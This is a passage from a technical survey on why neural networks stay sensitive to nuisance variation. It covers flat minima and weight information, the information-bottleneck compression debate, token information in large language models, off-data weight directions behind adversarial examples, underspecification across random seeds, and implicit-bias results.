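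Even with a proper prior, the information in the weights can be far larger than the mutual information between the weights and the data. In a toy experiment, Achille and colleagues trained a model to estimate the mean of 100 numbers. The information in the weights was 4,000 to 5,000 nats under the best Gaussian prior, while the mutual information was only about 4 nats.

Photographs violate the assumption of uncorrelated inputs because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Correlation lets a unit average out the noise on its weights. In the extreme case of 4,096 identical pixels, a unit that weights them equally carries more than 4 nats of information about them at α = 1, whereas the bound for uncorrelated inputs is 1.23 nats.

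The use of squared error matters because most classifiers train instead with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probability on the correct label. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) warn in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* that large weights can make a cross-entropy minimum look flat. Suppose a network classifying a photograph scores "mug" 5 points above "bowl", giving "mug" a probability of 99.3%. Doubling the last layer's weights and offsets raises this lead to 10 points. The main part of the curvature falls at least 36-fold because the loss has levelled off, but the lead becomes twice as sensitive to changes in the photograph.

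### Sensitivity in trained networks

Chen and colleagues extend Ma and Ying's inequality to networks with several outputs and to every layer. They measure sensitivity as the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change in the input, averaged over inputs. They call low sensitivity "compression", although it does not reduce the number of weights or activations.

Their extension also shows that flatness can limit changes in the output without limiting changes in the representation. To bound how much a hidden layer moves, they divide by the smallest factor by which the later layers can scale a change in its activations. For the layer just before the output, this factor is zero whenever the layer has more units than there are classes, so the bound becomes infinite. If 4,096 units feed 1,000 classes, the activations can move in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting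 the output, and flatness doesn't limit that movement. The bound is more favourable for language models because their vocabularies usually have more entries than their layers have units.

Ma and Ying found strong correlations between weight gradients and input gradients in two small image classifiers, one of which was VGG-11, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues later tracked sharpness and sensitivity while training the same kind of network. Once the training loss was close to zero, the two fell together, and higher learning rates or smaller batches lowered both. With batches of 32, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps, but the volume into which the network mapped a small region of inputs kept shrinking, so sharpness cannot be the only cause of that contraction.

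They then trained 100 networks in each of three settings: VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, LeNet (an older convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, and a four-layer fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Within each setting, they varied the learning rate, batch size and random starting weights. Sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness in all three settings.

In the fully connected networks, sensitivity correlated negatively with the bound based on first-layer weights, so networks with higher bounds tended to be less sensitive. Much of the bound's looseness came from replacing the gradient for the first layer's weights with the gradient for all weights, and the correlation was positive before that step. A version that sums sensitivity and weight norms over all layers correlated positively in every setting.

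The first-layer norm can also distort comparisons. Ma and Ying recorded it rising from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 training steps on FashionMNIST. Their bound contains the square of this norm, which therefore grew almost fivefold and could offset a substantial fall in sharpness. They argue that the norm doesn't grow without limit because training keeps neighbouring layers roughly balanced, and it did level off in their measurements.

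The largest comparison covers 181 pretrained vision transformers, which are image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. Chen and colleagues computed sharpness with squared error, although the models had been trained with cross-entropy. They saw no correlation between sharpness and sensitivity until they adjusted sharpness for the size of the weights and sensitivity for the size of the inputs. After these adjustments, lower sharpness generally went with lower sensitivity. Some model families formed clusters far from the trend, including the MobileViT models and two FastViT models. The comparison is observational, and the models differ in architecture, data and training method, any of which could affect both sharpness and sensitivity.

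These bounds on the input gradient apply at the inputs where sharpness is measured, normally the training examples. When Chen and colleagues measured VGG-11 on held-out images, sharpness and sensitivity both rose during training instead of falling, and both were higher still for images the network misclassified. A network can therefore become flatter and less sensitive at its training images while becoming more sensitive at new ones.

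## Whether large networks discard input information as they train

Low-information weights and flat minima limit a network's sensitivity, but only if training leads to them. The main reason to expect that it does is that noise in stochastic gradient descent tends to push the weights out of sharp minima.

### Gradient noise and flat minima

Achille and colleagues make this precise with a classical formula for how long a randomly moving particle stays in a valley. By this formula, training behaves as if it minimised a free energy instead of the loss L alone:

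L(w) + (T/2) · log |F(w)|.

Here |F(w)| is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which is large at sharp minima, and the temperature T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose the determinant is 100 times larger at one minimum than at another. At T = 0.01, the sharper minimum has an extra penalty of 0.023, so the noise favours the flatter one unless its loss is more than 0.023 higher. At T = 0.001, the extra penalty is only 0.0023. Higher learning rates and smaller batches should therefore lead to flatter minima, which agrees with the low Fisher information that Achille and colleagues measured after small-batch training.

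The derivation assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, but real gradient noise is very uneven. Achille and colleagues rely on later work that extends the formula to uneven noise. In that case the escape times change, but the preference for flat minima remains. A large network also has many directions in which the loss doesn't change. These make the determinant zero, so the formula can apply only to the remaining directions.

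The argument compares one minimum with another, so it doesn't imply that information in the weights falls during training. Achille and colleagues saw it rise. As a small network learned to separate two classes of points in a plane, the logarithm of |F| grew while the boundary between the classes became more complex. They report a similar result on CIFAR-10. At best, then, the argument supports the claim that among weights that fit the data about equally well, training tends to find those with less information.

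Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection limits what this preference can explain. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) extends the objection to other changes of the coordinates used for the weights. These changes can alter flatness without altering the network's response to a brighter photograph, so flatness alone cannot determine sensitivity. This doesn't refute the argument from noise, because training takes place in one particular coordinate system. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure designed to avoid the problem.

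*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly, and relates sharpness to the complexity of the learned function. On this view, a task with a complicated boundary may require a sharp minimum. Achille and colleagues accept that flatness may not be enough. In their analysis, the information that weights hold about the data also depends on how much the final weights move when the training data change slightly.

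### Why the exact information doesn't change

A more direct approach is to measure whether a network's activations lose information about the input during training. But for a network without internal noise, the exact mutual information between input and activations is uninformative.

A unit that computes tanh(wx), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, never gives the same output for two different inputs, so its exact output always identifies x. If x is continuous, the output has unlimited digits and the mutual information between x and the output is infinite. If x is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, the mutual information is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training.

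Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that this holds for whole layers of such units for almost all weight settings, even when later layers are narrower. The network can encode the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations. Any reported rise or fall for such a network must therefore come from the measurement method.

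### The dispute over a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, obtained finite values for mutual information by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recording only which bin each unit's activation fell into. Their networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 tanh units and learned to assign yes-or-no labels to patterns of 12 binary inputs.

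In Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments, the layers gained information about the label over the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. They called this second period the compression phase and attributed the loss to gradient noise. After about 350 passes, the gradient's variation between batches became much larger than its average, and the weights began to move randomly among settings with low training error. They argued that this random movement leaves each layer with as little information about the input as the training error allows.

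If this were right, gradient noise would both favour low-information weights and remove irrelevant detail from the activations. But in their own experiments, when they trained on just 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common unit that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The tanh networks compressed the input, but the ReLU layers gained information about it throughout training. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference when measured with a different estimator.

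A model with a single hidden unit shows why. The unit receives a random number x from a bell-shaped distribution and computes tanh(wx), which is then rounded into 30 bins. When w is small, the outputs are close to zero and fill only a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, so nearly all of them fall in the two outermost bins. The measured information then drops to about 1 bit, even though the exact outputs still identify x. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero, but the positive outputs keep spreading as w grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

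Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks with gradients computed from the whole training set, which removes the noise between batches. The networks compressed about as much as before, so batch noise was not the main cause.

Their last experiment addresses nuisance variation more directly, because only some of the inputs mattered for the task. During training, the hidden layer's information about the irrelevant inputs fell, although its total information about the input rose. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate phase afterwards. Total input information is therefore a poor guide to nuisance information.

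Goldfeld and colleagues avoided having to choose bins by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit, both in training and in use, which made the mutual information finite and meaningful. A digit classifier made about 50 errors with or without the noise. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, information about the input fell during training because the activations of inputs from the same class moved closer together, until the noise made them hard to tell apart.

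They concluded that the earlier binned measurements had tracked this clustering. When they added a penalty that stopped the units from saturating, the tight clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. In the network that compressed, the test loss began to rise after about 3,200 passes while compression continued. They also built a small network that compressed without saturating units, so saturation is not the only cause of clustering.

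In a more realistic convolutional network for digits, the signs of the activations in each layer were enough to identify almost all of the 10,000 test images throughout training. The last layers still grouped the images by class, with images of the same digit moving closer together relative to images of different digits.

*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression again, using a different family of estimators. A review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), found that gradient noise could not be the only cause of compression, and that estimates of how much input information wide or convolutional layers keep often stayed at their maximum. Large networks consist mostly of wide layers, so the original experiments are weak evidence about them.

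### Networks that keep everything

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, took the opposite approach and built an image classifier that cannot discard information until its final step. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

(a, b) → (b, a + G(b)),

where G is an ordinary stack of convolutions. To undo the block, take b from the output, compute G(b) and subtract it. G itself need not be reversible. (The full design also rearranges the activations between blocks, which is reversible too.)

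On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a version of the reversible network with 29 million weights had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a standard 50-layer ResNet with 26 million weights. A wider version matched the ResNet's error rate but needed 181 million weights. The reversible network lost information only in the final averaging and projection onto the classes.

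Good accuracy on natural images therefore doesn't require hidden layers to discard nuisance information, although ordinary classifiers may still do so. Jacobsen and colleagues cite attempts to reconstruct images from the activations of ordinary classifiers, which suggest that later layers depend less on geometry and lighting.

The reversible network handled irrelevant variation by shrinking it. With depth, it contracted distances and separated the classes, so changing the input in many directions barely moved the activations. Recovering the input's details along those directions required measuring very small differences in the activations.

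Language models appear to be reversible without any special design. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts always produce different activations, so the activations determine the prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the components of a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, are not reversible for arbitrary numerical inputs, but the whole model is reversible for the inputs it actually receives.

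If the activations determine the prompt, they also determine its layout, so they cannot be statistically independent of it. Suppose half of all prompts put each answer option on its own line and half run the options together. The exact activations then carry 1 bit of information about the layout, the maximum possible, however long training lasts. The layout can still be more or less prominent in the activations, and the answer may or may not depend on it.

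### Token information in large language models

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured a coarse kind of information in models with billions of weights. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes many activations for each token at every layer. Rounding each activation separately would take too much memory at this scale, so the researchers used a method called soft entropy.

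The method scales each list of activations to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and compares it with 100 random reference directions. Each token gets a set of 100 weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for closer directions. Averaging these weights over all tokens gives one distribution, and H(Z) is its entropy divided by log 100, which lies between 0 and 1. The information about a label X is

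I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) · H(Z|x),

where H(Z|x) is the same entropy computed only from tokens with label x. The final figure is an average over layers. If every occurrence of "bank" points in one direction and other words point elsewhere, the activations carry much information about the current token. If the direction depends mainly on the surrounding sentence, they carry less.

Conklin and colleagues' input label was the current token, alone or with the one, two or three tokens before it. Their output label was the same number of tokens that follow.

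They applied this to training checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using 10,000 samples of web text. Information about the next token rose at first. Once the training loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held roughly steady. With labels of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell during this later period. The pattern persisted with 50 reference directions instead of 100 and with two other collections of text.

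The 32-billion-weight OLMo2 model followed a similar course. The 1-billion-weight OLMo2 model and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights, went through the initial rise but then fluctuated without compressing much. Conklin and colleagues infer that models below about 7 billion weights have difficulty compressing.

Results from Pythia, an older family of models, suggest that the size threshold for compression varies. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights compressed input information, while the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining it late in training. Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2 model. The amount of training data relative to the model's size seems to matter more than size alone.

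Conklin and colleagues then compared finished models from different families. They divided the information that a model's activations hold about the next token by the information they hold about the current token, and called the ratio optimality. A ratio of 1 means that the two amounts are equal. Most of the 75 models they plotted had a ratio near 1. Across 47 models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Information about the current token had a correlation of −0.38 with performance, and information about the next token had almost none. Optimality didn't predict performance on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions (correlation 0.07).

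"Optimal" here loosely means close to the line where the two kinds of information are equal. This line replaced the true limit on compression, which was too hard to compute for modern vocabularies. A representation that held almost no information about either token could also lie near it.

These results are the best evidence that large models lose some input information as they train, but they cover only the identity of up to four neighbouring tokens. Part of the change could reflect a shift towards context, since larger models held proportionally less information about the current token and more about the tokens before it. The layout of a long question can span hundreds of tokens, and a model could retain information about that layout while losing information about individual tokens.

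The same method could directly measure how much information the activations contain about layout, using layout as the label. Conklin and colleagues similarly measured how much information the activations contained about whether people had preferred a response. Across the 47 models, this measure had a correlation of 0.76 with benchmark performance.

### Information that is present and information that is used

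Researchers usually look for a particular nuisance by training a small program, called a probe, to predict it from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network's output may not depend on it. Suppose a representation has two numbers, one for the object and one for the lighting, and the output layer uses only the first. A probe can recover the lighting perfectly even though changing it never changes the output. Effective information, which counts only what would survive noise added to the weights, is one attempt to exclude such unused detail.

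The gap also affects comparisons between networks. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, point out that two networks can support the same simple probes while responding to different small changes in the image, so they compare the networks' sensitivities to such changes. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input, a small input change v moves the representation by a squared distance of about vᵀJᵀJv. Averaging JᵀJ over many images shows which changes a representation amplifies and which it suppresses. This average describes the representation rather than the output, so finding out what the network's answer depends on still requires changing the nuisance and observing the output.

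In *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026) studied robot controllers built on pretrained image or video generators. In a simulator, they rendered the same scene with different lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and sensor noise, none of which changed what the robot should do. For each altered image, they recorded the displacement d, the difference between the controller's activations on that image and on the clean one.

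They then asked whether these displacements resembled the differences between scenes. The activations of 40 clean scenes vary along at most 39 independent directions. If P projects onto those directions, the nuisance orthogonality is

1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖²,

averaged over scenes and layers. At 1, the nuisance moves the activations only in directions that do not distinguish the clean scenes, and at 0, only in directions that do. High orthogonality does not mean that the nuisance is absent, but it should be easier for later training to ignore.

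Among nine generators, those with higher orthogonality before robot training tended to have more robust controllers after it. Wan2.2, a video generator, had an orthogonality score of 0.594, and its controller succeeded in 46.5% of altered scenes. FLUX.2, an image generator that can also edit pictures, scored 0.799 and reached 89.0%. The same architecture without pretraining scored 0.724 and reached 63.9%. Across all nine, the published averages for orthogonality and success have a correlation of about 0.91, or 0.79 without Wan2.2. For lighting alone, the correlation is only about 0.48, which is weak evidence with nine models.

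Even the high scores, 0.6 to 0.8, leave considerable overlap between the changes nuisances cause and the directions that distinguish scenes. A random displacement in a space of 3,000 dimensions would score about 0.987 against 39 such directions, so nuisances move the activations along them far more than chance would predict. The reference set is also small, and adding scenes would cover more directions and lower the scores. Chun and colleagues note that their evidence is observational and comes only from simulation.

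They also measured how robot training changed the representations. With FLUX.2, the variance between clean scenes grew 13.4-fold, while the nuisance displacements grew 2.73-fold along the scene directions and 2.48-fold outside them. With Wan2.2, the variance between scenes grew 4.42-fold, while the displacements grew 5.63-fold along the scene directions and 3.18-fold outside them. Training did not erase the nuisances in either case. The FLUX.2 controller, the more robust of the two, became less sensitive to them in relative terms because the differences between scenes grew much faster.

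## Why the training loss leaves some sensitivities unpenalised

A network can remain sensitive to nuisance variation after training because gradient descent removes only sensitivities that raise the loss on the training examples. It strengthens sensitivities that lower the loss, such as reliance on a background that predicts the label. Other sensitivities have little or no effect on the loss, so a network can fit its training data and still have them.

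### Inputs that never vary

The gradient for a first-layer weight is the product of two numbers: the value of the input that the weight multiplies, and the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's total input. If an input is zero in every training example, this product is always zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. (An input with a constant value other than zero acts as an offset, which training can adjust.)

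Suppose a classifier adds up weighted inputs and outputs "mug" if the score is positive and "bowl" if it is negative. For a given mug, the one input the classifier uses contributes 2 to the score. Another 1,000 inputs, each with a leftover weight of +0.1 or −0.1, are zero throughout the training data, so they contribute nothing to the score of any training example. But shifting each of them by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2, and a slightly larger shift changes the output to "bowl".

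These 1,000 weights hold no information in Achille and colleagues' sense. The training loss is the same whatever values they take, so it is flat in all 1,000 directions. The best cloud Q for these weights is therefore the prior P, and they add nothing to the KL divergence. So a network can have little information in its weights and still be highly sensitive to its input.

This is consistent with Ma and Ying's bound, which includes the norm of the first-layer weights as well as the sharpness. If the used input is 1 and its weight is 2, the leftover weights raise both that norm and the input gradient from 2 to 3.74 but leave the sharpness unchanged.

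Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including leftover weights. At 0.1% per step, it reduces the leftover weights to 0.67% of their starting values after 5,000 steps. If training holds the score at 2, the shift needed on each unused input rises from 0.02 to about 3.

### A theorem for data in a subspace

Every input can vary across the training data while some combinations of inputs, called off-data directions, stay constant. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equal, their difference is always zero.

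Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed networks of the form

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

with d inputs and m hidden units. The training data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, which leaves ℓ off-data directions. The first-layer weights start as independent Gaussian values with variance 1/d. The output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m, so only the first layer learns.

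Take any point in the subspace at which k hidden units are active. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the input gradient that points off the data has a norm of at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the units are active and nearly all directions are off-data, this is about 0.5, regardless of the network's width or how long it trains.

The proof starts by rotating the coordinates so that the data occupy the first d − ℓ of them and are zero in the rest. This rotation doesn't change the distribution of the Gaussian starting weights. The last ℓ coordinates of each weight vector get no gradient, so they keep their starting values. The off-data part of the input gradient is the sum of these starting values over the k active units, each multiplied by its unit's output weight. Each coordinate of this sum has variance k/(md), so its squared length is about kℓ/(md) and is unlikely to be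 less than half of that.

A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, but a further theorem shows that one off-data direction can flip the label of every point in the subspace. If a quarter of the units are active and have output weights that oppose the current label, the required shift is at most about 45 times the score. But the theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows only about 200 hidden units for a 224×224 colour image. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their proof method.

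They also prove that the off-data gradient has an upper bound proportional to the initial scale of the weights. Reducing the weights' initial standard deviation from 1/√d to 1/(d√2) limits the gradient to at most 1/√d. L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights that has the same effect here as weight decay, multiplies the bound by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty.

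Melamed and colleagues projected images of handwritten digits onto a 32-dimensional subspace and trained three-layer networks with different initial scales. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the distance to the decision boundary in directions outside the subspace, but hardly changed it within the subspace. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the experiment changed only the starting scale. However, the projection artificially removed all variation outside the subspace. In the original CIFAR-10 images, 216 of 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary a little along the others.

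Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights would stop mattering if training ran to convergence. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, the weights the network uses grow without limit, while the leftover weights stay the same. If the score in the example rose from 2 to 200, the shift needed would rise from 0.02 to 2. They describe a different vulnerability that would remain after convergence. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset in directions that otherwise carry no signal. The trained network responds to these offsets, so the more such directions there are, the smaller the attack needed, regardless of the starting weights.

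### Directions that barely vary

If an input varies only slightly, its weight still gets a gradient but can take extremely long to learn. Suppose a linear model with squared-error loss has two inputs, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The error in each weight shrinks at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the variance of its input. At a learning rate of 0.5, the error in the first weight halves at every step, while the error in the second takes about 13,900 steps to halve. This problem is called ill-conditioning, and raising the learning rate to speed up the slow weight would soon make the fast one unstable.

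Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are slow to learn useful features that vary little. In their example of telling birds from insects, wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but a hummingbird has shorter wings than some insects. The presence of a beak distinguishes the remaining birds, although it varies much less. A classifier learns to use wing length quickly and the beak slowly. In the meantime, its boundary may classify every example correctly but pass very close to some of them.

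In logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the time needed to learn the low-variance weights grows with the squared ratio of the standard deviation in the high-variance directions to that in the low-variance directions. The loss falls quickly to a level set by how much the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, then falls slowly. If the overlap is small, this level is close to zero, so training appears to have converged.

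By the same arithmetic, a leftover weight of 0.1 on an input with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically moves the score by 0.001, which barely changes the loss. Something like the subspace theorem therefore plausibly holds for real images, even though they still vary slightly in the off-data directions.

To test their account, Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks for 1,000 passes through the data. The training loss was near zero after about 10 passes, but accuracy under attack kept rising. It rose faster with an optimiser that takes larger steps in directions of low curvature. On handwritten digits, that optimiser reached about 80% accuracy against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier study had reported 3.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with a standard optimiser gave about 60% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255,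 where earlier work had found 0%.

These gains may be partly an artefact. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which becomes tiny after such long training. If the gradient rounds to zero, the attack stalls and the network appears more robust than it is. The gains also disappeared when the networks included batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch and is common in image classifiers.

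### Gradients that vanish once examples fit

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example with score s in favour of the correct label is log(1 + e^(−s)). Its gradient with respect to the score has size 1/(1 + e^s), which is 0.12 at a score of 2 and 0.000045 at a score of 10. Every weight's gradient contains this factor, so training almost stops once the network fits all its examples confidently, even if the network is still sensitive to nuisance variation.

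This weakens the objection that leftover weights stop mattering at convergence. In the mug example, suppose the used input equals 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Raising the score from 2 to 10 takes about 220,000 steps, and raising it to 20 takes nearly 5 billion. The shift needed on each unused input would increase to only 0.1 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. Gradient descent converges to this boundary, but for almost all starting weights that already classify both points correctly, the distance left to 0 shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps. This is because the boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator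 settles at a value that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like ln(t).

In simulations by Smorodinsky and colleagues, the numerator settled at 1 or more in about 10% of successful runs. Those runs would need more than 10⁴³ steps to get within 0.01 of the best boundary. But at the learning rate used, 0.05, a network with a numerator of 1 would already have a margin of about 0.9 after a million steps. The theorem therefore shows that the last improvements are slow, but it does not show that the network is badly vulnerable. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but their proof does not cover larger networks.

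### Rare inputs

The training loss is an average, so a group of examples affects it in proportion to the group's size. If 10 of 100,000 training photographs show objects under green light and each has a loss of 3, together they add only 0.0003 to the average. If training also penalises information in the weights, fitting these photographs can increase the total being minimised. For example, if handling green light takes 20 nats and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.0001, the penalty is 0.002, several times the possible reduction in loss, so the solution with the lowest total gets these photographs wrong.

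Without such a penalty, a large network will usually fit the ten photographs eventually, because the gradients from the other examples vanish. But it may do so by memorising them, which need not help with an eleventh. The training set may also contain no examples of a very rare condition.

Rare failures barely change test scores for the same reason. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a classifier of skin conditions. Only 109 of its test images, less than 3%, showed one of the darker skin types, so a fall of ten percentage points in accuracy on that group would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points. They trained ten versions of the classifier that differed only in some random starting weights. Accuracy on another skin type, with 798 images, varied between versions somewhat more than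 chance would explain (p = 0.03). The group of 109 images was too small to tell whether the same was true there.

### Networks that tie on test data

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, depending on arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They distinguish this from training data that reward the wrong cue, which should make every well-trained network fail in the same way.

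Early epidemic data, for example, are enough to estimate how fast infections are growing, but not to tell whether transmission and recovery are both fast or both slow. In a standard epidemic model, parameter values that fit the early data equally well can give predicted peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on heavily corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

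| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary test images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images. On average, two copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images and 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

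Language models with nearly the same accuracy also differed in their sensitivity to gender. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to, using different random seeds. Accuracy on this task was between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences in which grammar determines the answer and the pronoun's gender is irrelevant. The models' tendency to match gender with occupation correlated with US employment statistics at between 0.26 and 0.51, depending on the seeds.

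These results show that ordinary test accuracy doesn't determine how a network handles nuisances, but they don't explain why all the copies did badly. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's mean accuracy by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. However, changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of networks with equal test accuracy, so a much more robust one might exist. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that comparisons between two medical imaging models should allow for the variation between seeds, which means more evidence is needed to call one better.

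### Noise on the weights and noise on the input

The theory of low-information weights suggests that tolerance of noise on the weights may select a robust network, even if test accuracy can't. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows exactly when this holds for two-layer linear networks.

Suppose x₂ is zero in all the training data, and a network that computes b·(a·x₁ + c·x₂) has to output x₁. It fits perfectly whenever ab = 1. Small random noise on the weights adds an error roughly proportional to a² + b² when x₁ has unit variance. This favours a = b = 1 and puts no limit on c. Noise on the inputs instead adds an error proportional to (ab)² + (bc)², which favours c = 0 but doesn't limit a and b separately.

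With a = b = 1 and c = 100, weight noise adds no more error than in any other solution, but the network amplifies changes in x₂ a hundredfold. With a = 100, b = 0.01 and c = 0, the output doesn't depend on x₂, but weight noise adds 5,000 times as much error as in the first case.

In general, if W₁ and W₂ are the first- and second-layer weight matrices and the columns of X are the training inputs, input noise favours a small ‖W₂W₁‖² and weight noise favours a small ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². The second expression depends on W₁ only through W₁X, so weight noise doesn't restrict how W₁ responds to directions outside the span of the training inputs.

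The result supports the theory that weights that tolerate noise produce representations without nuisance information, but in these networks this holds only for nuisances that vary during training. The solutions most tolerant of weight noise remove this variation from the hidden layer, whereas solutions that tolerate only input noise can keep it there and cancel it in the second layer.

Braun and colleagues checked this with networks of 1,024 ReLU units that classified handwritten digits. They modified trained networks without changing their output on the training images. Adding weights in directions absent from the images made the networks worse under input noise but not under weight noise. Rescaling units or adding idle ones made them worse only under weight noise. The researchers built these networks by hand, so the experiment shows that such solutions exist, not that training finds them.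 Melamed and colleagues proved that training does find them in two-layer networks with standard starting weights.

### Large margins in weight space

Some sensitivities arise because gradient descent prefers certain solutions among those that fit the data, a tendency called implicit bias. For a class of ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, earlier work had shown that, once every training example is correct, long training with very small steps moves the weights towards solutions of this problem:

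minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Here θ contains all the weights and yᵢ is +1 or −1. The solutions may be only locally optimal. For linear classifiers, classifying every example confidently with small weights puts the boundary as far from the data as possible. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that in two-layer ReLU networks it can instead put the boundary close to the data, which makes the network non-robust.

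Suppose there are 261 training examples, all at right angles, each with 784 inputs and a length of 28. A robust network can use one hidden unit per example, which responds only near that example. Flipping a label then takes a shift of more than 7. A linear classifier can instead have a weight vector equal to the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. This needs much smaller weights, but moving an input against the sum lowers every example's contribution to the score. A shift of about 1.7 is enough to flip any label.

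Vardi and colleagues show that every solution that training can converge to in their setting has this weakness, whatever the network's width or starting weights. The same shift, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips the prediction on every training example, for every such network trained on the same data. This shift lies in the span of the data, unlike the shifts in the subspace theorem.

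The proof requires the examples to be nearly perpendicular and fewer in number than the input dimensions. Real image collections violate both conditions. In experiments, the same kind of shift still changed the network's classification of almost all examples in datasets much larger than the input dimension. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that networks trained on clustered data have a related weakness. Their hidden units learn averages of the cluster centres instead of separate features, which makes the networks vulnerable to shifts along those averages. They also found this effect on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. However, Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Min and Vidal that shallow networks with a polynomial version of ReLU learn robust solutions on clustered data.

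### The dimpled manifold

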